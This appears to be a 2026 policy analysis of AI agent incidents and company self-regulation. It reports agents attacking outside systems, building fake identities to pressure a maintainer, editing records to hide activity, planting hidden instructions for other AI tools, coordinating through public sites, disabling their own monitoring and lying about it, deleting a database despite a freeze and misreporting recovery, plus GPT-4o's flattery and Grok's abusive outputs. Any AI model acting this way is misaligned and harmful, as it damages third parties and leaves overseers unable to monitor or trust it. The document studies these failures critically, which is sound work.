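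The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same weeks. It had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5, which did 43 of the runs, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

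In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent messages and files to real people, planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to pick up, and posted public notes on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found these notes and reused the accounts.

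The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public thought it was suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being careful.

AISI's security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The public report came out on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

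The test was partly at fault. A mistake in the prompt led some agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, a point in its technical report that the legal news service Out-Law highlights. But other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI is a public body with no product to sell, yet it made much the same mistake as the companies. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Moving tests from companies to a government agency would therefore not have been enough to keep agents away from strangers' systems. AISI does appear to have noticed the problem and told people about it faster than the companies did.

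Similar incidents continued after the summer's repairs. In October, AI agents in a Trajectory Labs test probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group.

### The Australian portal and OpenAI's other cases

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal during an evaluation. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. Bouke calls the site a government statistics portal, while Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls it a Medicare data portal, after the country's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, which suggests that the portal held figures about Medicare rather than patients' records.

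The delay in disclosure is harder to excuse than the damage. OpenAI detected the intrusion fifteen days before it published its long report on Hugging Face, but the Australian government did not hear about the intrusion until September.

From September, OpenAI also published shorter reports on its agents' misbehaviour. These covered 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Many seem minor. The September disclosures in Bouke's audit include an agent that used a leaged access key and fabricated data, agents that passed material to each other through public file-hosting sites, and one that uploaded files to the internet so that it could cite them. That last case dates from October 2025, eleven months before anyone outside OpenAI heard of it.

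On 20 October OpenAI described two more incidents, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These two incidents may be the most worrying in the series, although they appear to have harmed no outsiders. Every other case in this section was discovered through a log or an alert. An agent that weakens monitoring, for whatever reason, makes its developer less likely to find the next incident.

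### How long it took

| Case | Happened | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Three other Claude incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Gemini | May | By late July | 18 September |
| Australian portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September |
| Meta's Muse Spark | July | By late July | August |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

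How long an incident goes unnoticed bears on whether the developer had control. By that measure, the Claude, Gemini and Australian cases were all temporary losses of control, and some lasted far longer than the nine days in which OpenAI did not know who had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were active for only part of that time. Anthropic's runs each ended after 10 to 34 hours, but for months afterward the company remained unaware of the incidents, and whatever the agents had left in other people's systems was still there.

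The time between noticing an incident and telling the public is better evidence of whether a company can regulate itself, and the companies differ a lot. Anthropic took six days to disclose its first three incidents. Google took about seven weeks, and OpenAI took a little over six weeks to disclose the incident involving the Australian portal.

The disclosures began when Hugging Face caught an intruder. That led to OpenAI's admission, which led Anthropic to search its transcripts. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the other laboratories in late July. Google and Meta seem to have been the last to learn what their models had done. If Hugging Face's defences had been slightly weaker, the incidents might have stayed hidden for considerably longer.

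### Agents that stopped, or tried to

Gemini behaved better than most. Sabin and Bouke both report that in all three intrusions it stopped once it identified the company as real. By then it had already broken in by guessing a password, so stopping only limited the harm.

Anthropic's research model also stopped, and in July the company cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. Anthropic then restarted the same model from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped again only about 5% of the time, so the original stop was mostly luck. Google has not published similar replays, so Gemini's three stops out of three are encouraging but only weak evidence of what it would do next time.

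In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target machine unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It identified the task as impossible and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The agent tried to abort seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it explored and found a machine that belonged to an outside party, then used a password from a file there to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the agent had used up its budget.

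Presumably none of this would have happened if the abort command had worked, and Anthropic is entirely responsible for that failure. But the agent was trying to quit because the task was hopeless, not because it objected to attacking a stranger. About 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machines belonged to an unrelated party, and none questioned whether it had permission.

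### What a company can establish about itself

Some findings require the model, the prompts and the full transcripts, and only the developer has all three. An outsider could not have run Anthropic's replays without an invitation. An outsider also could not have discovered that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse alignment in the released version, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls the choice a mistake, an admission it is unlikely to have made up.

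It is hard to doubt that the incidents happened. GitHub confirmed that agents in AISI's tests had broken its terms of service, PyPI's own systems removed the malicious package, and AISI has nothing to advertise. Out-Law reports that some commentators still wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. That suspicion is more plausible about the tone of companies' accounts, since a company can describe a lapse in a way that also makes its product sound powerful.

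A more ordinary weakness is that the company chooses which cases to include. In September, Anthropic accurately said that in its four incidents Claude never coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what it had done. The assessment leaves out AISI's tests, which Anthropic plans to cover separately. In those tests, agents did both, and Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all of the recorded actions. Readers who saw only Anthropic's cases would get a milder picture of the same model.

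Searches can also miss transcripts. Anthropic's July review of about 141,000 runs relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, and the agent overlooked a set that had internet access. That set included the January incident, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

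That search is huge, but it depends on Claude's reading. When Anthropic tried one of its standard monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The larger search did find all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but this tests the method only on cases people had already found.

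The biggest gap in incident reports is failed attempts. A company usually writes a report because an agent's attempt succeeded, so the report describes that attempt. In the 22 incident reports that Bouke audited, he found neither the number of out-of-scope attempts before the successful one nor the number that the environment blocked. Without those numbers, a reader cannot distinguish an agent that succeeded on its first attempt from one that made a thousand. AISI comes closest to filling this gap, since many of the 19 actions it listed had failed.

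Bouke also found that nine of the reports leave it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and that five do not include whether the agent tried to stop. Only the report on the failed abort command establishes whether the agent had any working way to stop. The others are of little help in determining whether agents refuse to stop or have no means of stopping.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, whereas OpenAI allowed six days on site. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms could let METR find cases Anthropic had not picked, which the limits on the Hugging Face investigation made very difficult.

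## Failures of released AI products

Most of the agents in those tests were not on sale in the form that did the damage. In July 2025 a customer had a comparable experience with one that was. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was spending twelve days building software with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. He told the agent to change nothing, and it deleted his live database. (This appears to be the wiped database that Stix and colleagues use as an example.)

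The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). The Stack quoted Replit's description of its rollback function, which covered database changes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in a log of AI incidents, nevertheless lists the loss as permanent. According to the entry, the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. That motive is a guess, and Lemkin allowed that the agent might not have known about the rollback.

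Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said staff were working through the weekend to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

Replit's agent did not obey a freeze that the company plainly wanted it to follow. Replit then put the live database out of the agent's reach, which it could have done before selling the tool. This did not make the agent more obedient, but it should work better than another instruction would. News reports from the same week are too early to confirm that it did.

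A company that cannot make its product behave reliably has lost some control of it, whereas a company that has a working restriction and decides not to use it still has control and is using it badly. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about what the company wanted, what it knew and what it could have switched off. The cases can also overlap, because a company may choose to keep selling a product unchanged after learning that it is unreliable.

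### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data, but it also made the model flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

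OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers on several measures and adjusting the model to favor answers that score well. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score and the other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

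OpenAI does not seem to have wanted this result. Its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". So the training went wrong mainly because OpenAI was unable to give the model the behavior it wanted.

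OpenAI's decision to launch the model is harder to excuse. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had written a rule against flattery, but none of its launch checks tested whether a new model followed it. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

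OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days was long enough to reach many people.

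OpenAI promised to treat this sort of bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good. Restoring the older version had removed one bad update, but the tendency to please users was apparently not limited to that update or to one company. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies demanding that they deal with "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as reported in PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025).

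### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, publicly answers users through an account on X, a social network that xAI also owned at the time. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that fed into the account. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. That evening xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

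The company's explanation changed over the following days. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The Grok team later blamed the code change, which it said had restored outdated instructions on how to treat users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the team had removed the old code and reworked the system, and was publishing Grok's new standing instructions. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through those instructions but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

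All three explanations could be partly true, but they imply different things about control. Leaving old code in place is an ordinary accident, and a company can quickly delete it. If a company can't steer its model away from extremism with instructions, that is a real lack of control, and Musk had little reason to make that up about his own product.

A decision by xAI also contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a public instruction telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI presumably did not want Grok to praise Hitler, but it deliberately loosened the restraints on a model whose reaction it could not predict, on a live public account.

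Six months later, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that Grok's image generator was also producing illegal Nazi and Islamic State material in response to users' requests. The image generator was a different part of the product, so the July fix may well have worked for what it covered, but xAI had apparently not applied the same care to images.

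### Grok's edited photographs

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users had already begun asking Grok's account on X to undress real people in photographs, and these requests then multiplied. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. X and xAI did not respond when the New York Times asked about the images.

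Estimates of how many images were sexualised depend on the definition. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children and arrived at 65%, or about three million. Musk has sued the group over earlier research on X (a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending), so the Times's separate count is useful. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of its sample.

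The figure for children is less certain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, states as fact that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated this number from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted swimwear as sexualised, so a court might not treat every image as abuse material, though even a small fraction of 23,000 would be a serious failure by X.

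On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could carry on for about another week, until X barred everyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to Futurism, X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal.

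The correction only partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still up on X on 15 January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported Reuters' finding that Grok would still make sexualised pictures of people even when the user said the people shown had not consented.

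Commentators disagree about what kind of failure this was. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) argues that AI companies must lack a reliable way of controlling their models, since such incidents keep happening even though scandals and lawsuits give the companies strong reasons to prevent them. It also questions how developers will control something smarter than a person if Musk can't stop Grok from undressing people in images after a public outcry.

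Vergnolle, who studied how the European Union's law on large online platforms should have applied to Grok, thinks xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The law requires X to assess the risks of its own service every year. X has produced three such reports, all publicly available, and none of them mentions Grok. One rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

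Vergnolle's argument is stronger. X could have stopped the account from editing photographs of real people at all, and the fall in numbers after 8 January shows that it could restrict the feature when it wanted to. The leotards and the requests that got past the new filter do look like inability, because it is hard to write a filter that catches every phrasing, but X did not need a perfect filter. The clearest evidence is that X knew what users were doing and had a restriction in force on one service, but left it off the app and the website. The Chicago Policy Review argument also assumes that all of a company's incentives favour prevention. On 6 January, while users were making the images in large numbers, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and nobody has shown that engagement figures delayed the response, but they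 gave X a reason to wait.

It is not yet established that X broke the law. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. As of 14 October, it was still gathering evidence and had not made even a provisional finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

### The suits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, all of which except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Dozens of private suits were already under way, including seven that the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) and another group filed in November 2025 over suicides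 and delusions.

The states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. According to the Florida Attorney General's summary, that state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

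OpenAI replies that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. In its answer to Florida, quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), it also pointed to a tool that estimates users' ages and gives a more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' examples may date from before then. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until those protections worked.

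These are allegations. The Chicago Policy Review article treats it as settled that chatbots have driven people into psychosis and sometimes suicide, but the plaintiffs in the private suits still have to prove it. A saved conversation can prove what ChatGPT wrote to someone, but it is much harder to prove that the person would otherwise have lived. The states may have an easier task, since they are suing under consumer protection laws and a large part of their case is that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was.

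In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that rewarding a model for answers users like can make it too agreeable, and connected this with risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance. The remaining dispute is mostly about intent. OpenAI says this was a side effect that it found and reversed within days, while the states say OpenAI kept the design because it was good for business. Technical tests of ChatGPT are unlikely to settle this. Internal messages showing who raised concerns, when, and how managers responded might, and the courts can order OpenAI to hand them over.

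This case can't yet be classified. If the states are right about the design, it belongs in the same category as Grok's photographs. If OpenAI is right, the problem began as inability, but OpenAI has known about it since at least April 2025, and its claim of inability weakens with every month that it keeps offering ChatGPT to vulnerable people. Common Sense Media's demand relies on this point. OpenAI may not know how to make ChatGPT safe for a fifteen-year-old in a crisis, but it does know, at least roughly, how to restrict it to adults.

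### Control that a company does not use

The GPT-4o update, the Replit agent and Grok's posts of July 2025 support the argument that AI companies have lost control of their products, because in each case the product did something its maker did not want. All three failures were temporary, and people ended them with ordinary tools such as an older version, a separate database or an off switch. Grok's photographs are a poor example, because X had the control it needed for most of that episode.

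Self-regulation is really tested when a harmful feature is popular, because the company then has to act against its own interest. Nobody needs to force a company to fix a product that embarrasses it and pleases no one. OpenAI faced a mild version of this conflict, since some users liked its flattering model. It made the wrong decision at first, then withdrew the update within days, without any regulator involved, and published a frank account of its mistake. X faced a stronger version and began by restricting the harmful feature to paying users.

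A regulator can order a company to use a restriction it already has. It can't order a company to use a training method that nobody has invented, although it can keep a product off the market until someone invents one. X, for example, promised to block certain images only where they are illegal, which let each country's law decide where X would use a restriction it could apply anywhere. In another example, unrelated to Grok, Ofcom's investigation found that some accounts without age checks could still reach pornography on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, so it had either not looked for the gap or not minded it.

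Outside regulation was slow, though. Nine months into its investigation, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken any rules. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots only within limits.

xAI is one company, and perhaps an unusually careless one, so defenders of self-regulation can fairly say that its conduct proves little about OpenAI or Anthropic. But other companies' better behaviour did not protect the women and children in the photographs, who had not chosen xAI's product.

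## What counts of incidents can and cannot show

Individual cases, however well documented, cannot show how common such failures are or whether they are becoming more common. Several organisations record AI incidents, but their totals cannot be read directly as the answer. By autumn 2026 the totals ranged from 22 to about 19,000, mainly because the organisations count different things.

### What each collection counts

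Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and its editors decide what to publish. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did, and the editors group all reports on the same incident under one number. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the database with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. By mid-November 2026, the numbering had reached 1828.

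Few of these incidents involve a developer losing control of an agent. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) categorized the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. The largest category, scams and impersonation, has 27. Agents and cybersecurity together account for 11, including a case in which a group allegedly used Google's Gemini to build phishing sites. In that case, the model did what its users wanted. Atherton had not yet processed several agent incidents from late July, so the counts are incomplete for the month in which the political dispute began.

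MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to sort the same database by cause and type of harm. The tracker adds no new incidents, so adding the two totals together would count everything twice. According to MIT, only 2% of the incidents happened before the AI system's release, so the counts include very few break-ins during tests.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs by far the largest collection. It uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In mid-November, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,051 entries. These include hazards, meaning harm that has not happened but plausibly could, and the software that classifies entries applies a loose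 standard. One entry from that week is about people cheating in exams with smart glasses, and another is about a robot start-up that failed to pay its staff after the chief executive borrowed company money to buy a house. The OECD also classed as an incident an anonymous, unverified claim that an Anthropic model had replaced most of a software workforce.

The Agent Incident Registry is narrower and more careful. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. The project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, calls the registry "verified", but in practice this means that the curators quoted a source's claim, not that they confirmed it independently. Only 184 records (38%) involve harm to a real party, and most of the others are weaknesses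 that researchers demonstrated or reported. The records that come closest to what people mean by losing control are the 82 in which an agent acted without any attacker prompting it, and 77 of those had real consequences. The team's employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that Kumar and colleagues disclose.

| Collection | One entry is | Entries come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
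| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | Submissions that editors approve | Numbered up to 1828, mid-November 2026 |
| MIT tracker | An entry in the AI Incident Database | Labels from a language model | The same incidents |
| OECD monitor | An incident or a possible future harm | News articles that software groups and classifies | About 19,051, mid-November 2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event, attack campaign or weakness involving an agent | 17 kinds of public source, which people review | 487, early September 2026 |

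### Screenshots on X

These collections would all miss most of the small failures that users experience, because an agent that ignores an instruction and loses somebody's files rarely makes the news. Three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for such cases in public posts instead.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. They found about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model filtered these down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post out of 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers do not share. They kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged those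 about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Most of the 698 incidents are fairly weak. 516 scored exactly 5, which under the scoring rules means that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post has some credibility problem. With a threshold of 6 instead of 5, the total would have been 182. An incident also did not have to be covert to qualify, so an agent that openly disobeyed its user could count as "scheming-related". No incident scored 9, and the only one that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

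The researchers tested Opus on 52 posts, where it agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the sort of post they picked, but it is weaker evidence about the other 183,000 or so, most of which contain nothing of interest. If Opus wrongly included one in a thousand of those, they would make up about a fifth of the 895.

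The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. They considered whether people were simply posting more about AI misbehaviour, but posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. Relative to the number of posts that passed the filter, incidents rose nearly threefold, from about 2 per thousand to about 6, so increased posting explains only part of the rise.

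That remaining factor is the most interesting trend in any of these collections, but it doesn't measure the rate of misbehaviour because it is based on posts rather than agent runs. If people who post on X gave agents three times as many tasks in March as in October, which is plausible for a new kind of product, the rate per task could have stayed flat. A shift from chatbots to agents would also raise the count even if no model got worse, because agents can delete files, which chatbots mostly can't do.

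The Centre has continued this work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. In August, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. But there had already been 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If July was only a little above 300, June had around 150 or 160, about half the March figure, and July was a return to roughly the earlier level. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) put the total for the year so far at more than 1,600, which also suggests that June was a low month. Agents may have behaved better in spring and then worse again, but it seems at least as likely that something changed in how people used them, what people posted or how the Observatory counted. July was also the month when OpenAI admitted that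 its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and users who had just read about that were probably quicker to post screenshots.

The OECD's software then picked up the news coverage, which appears in the OECD's monitor as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). As a result, 300 incidents in one collection count as one incident in another.

### Why a rising count need not mean a rising rate

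A published count of incidents is roughly the product of four numbers: the number of runs, the share of runs that went wrong, the share of those failures that someone detected, and the share of detected failures that someone disclosed. Only the failure rate describes how the agents behave, but a change in any of the other three also changes the count.

Suppose Company X and Company Y each have 100 incidents, but X runs its agents ten times as often, watches them more closely and is more open about what it finds.

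| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| True rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Detected | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
| Disclosed | 40 (half of those) | 5 (a quarter of those) |
| Disclosed incidents per run | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The public sees 40 incidents at X and 5 at Y, so X looks eight times worse, although its agents go wrong a tenth as often. People usually suggest publishing the number of runs too, but Y would then look only 25% worse per run, when it is really ten times worse. If Y adopted X's monitoring and openness, its published count would rise from 5 to 40 without any change in its agents.

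*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluator METR, includes 24 incidents that companies had published. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it releases alongside its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's higher count is much more likely to reflect how much it publishes than how safe its products are, and the lack of incidents from the other three companies doesn't show that their products are safe. METR warns that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

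Detection can also change abruptly. In September, after news of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used in May, volunteers looked for other places where agents had gathered and kept finding them (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). A plot of incidents by publication date therefore shows a surge in September that partly reflects people searching harder.

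The AI Incident Database has the same problem on a larger scale. It added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, according to Atherton's 2025 roundup, and 108 in the following three months. It added 148 between May and July 2026 and another 210 by mid-November. The pace nearly doubled within about a year. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

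Press attention affects the OECD's total most directly, since its monitor is built from news reports. It listed about 17,048 entries in mid-September, roughly 2,000 more than two months earlier. But over a longer period, incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. Neither the rise nor the fall is much evidence for the companies' critics or defenders. The proportion falls when other AI news grows faster than news of incidents, so a surge in articles about share prices and data centres would lower it even if AI systems were becoming more dangerous.

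Counts can also mislead about which systems are dangerous. Among the Agent Incident Registry's 336 records of generative AI agents that acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for simple assistants. Much of this gap reflects where the records came from. Researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records, and such records almost never involve harm. Among events in actual use or without an attacker, the gap nearly disappears, with harm in 6 of 7 assistant records and 30 of 33 fully autonomous ones. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with real harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore refuse to calculate failure rates or rank companies. They also note that people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

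Two testers have published something like an incident rate. AISI's is about 8% of runs, more than 800 times Irregular's, which is less than 0.01% of advanced simulations. AISI's agents had open internet access, whereas Irregular counted across many scenarios, most of which presumably gave an agent no route to a real company. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for an agent that a customer uses to book flights or write software.

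A count is still useful as a minimum. Even if a third of the 698 incidents found in the search of X were wrongly included, about 465 would remain from five months. Many of them may involve the same few products, but they are enough to show that such behaviour also occurs outside contrived experiments. The count cannot show whether companies are losing control faster than before.

Self-regulation could suffer if outsiders judge companies by these totals. A company that searches its old transcripts and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. As long as searching and publishing are voluntary, a company that cares about its reputation has some reason to do less of both.

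### Bouke's 22 incidents

Bouke instead studied 22 incidents in detail. The audit covers January 2025 to 26 September 2026 and includes an incident only if the developer, the tester or a public authority published its own account of it.

| Where it happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | 12 |
| Internal tests | 6 |
| Training or evaluation environments that reached public services | 3 |
| Deployment | 1 |

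So 21 of the 22 occurred before or outside ordinary customer use, whereas MIT's labels put about 98% of incidents after release. Both figures could be accurate for their own collections. Bouke's rule requires detailed reports, which companies write about their own tests, while journalists and users mostly see released products. Neither collection can show whether agents are more dangerous in the laboratory or on the market.

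In six of the 22 incidents, the agent had a task that it could not complete within the rules. Seven incidents involved several agents, which always communicated through a channel not intended for that purpose, such as a package store or a public wiki. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. The other two were experiments that researchers designed so that nothing could leave the sandbox.

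Bouke takes the figure of 20 out of 22 as a sign that permissive environments often contribute to a loss of control. The individual reports support this, since 19 of them describe an open route to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. But the figure alone is weak evidence, because a list of incidents includes very few cases in which restrictions worked.

### Attempts and open doors

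To separate the agent's part in an incident from the environment's, Bouke uses a short formula:

e = a × b

Here *a* is the chance that an agent tries something out of scope on a given attempt at its task, *b* is the chance that such a try succeeds, and *e* is the chance of an out-of-scope effect on that attempt. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox on one attempt in ten and the sandbox fails one time in a hundred, *e* is 1 in 1,000. An agent that tries only once in a thousand attempts, in a sandbox with no working barrier, has the same *e*. The two agents would cause incidents at the same rate, even though the first behaves much worse and is in a much better sandbox.

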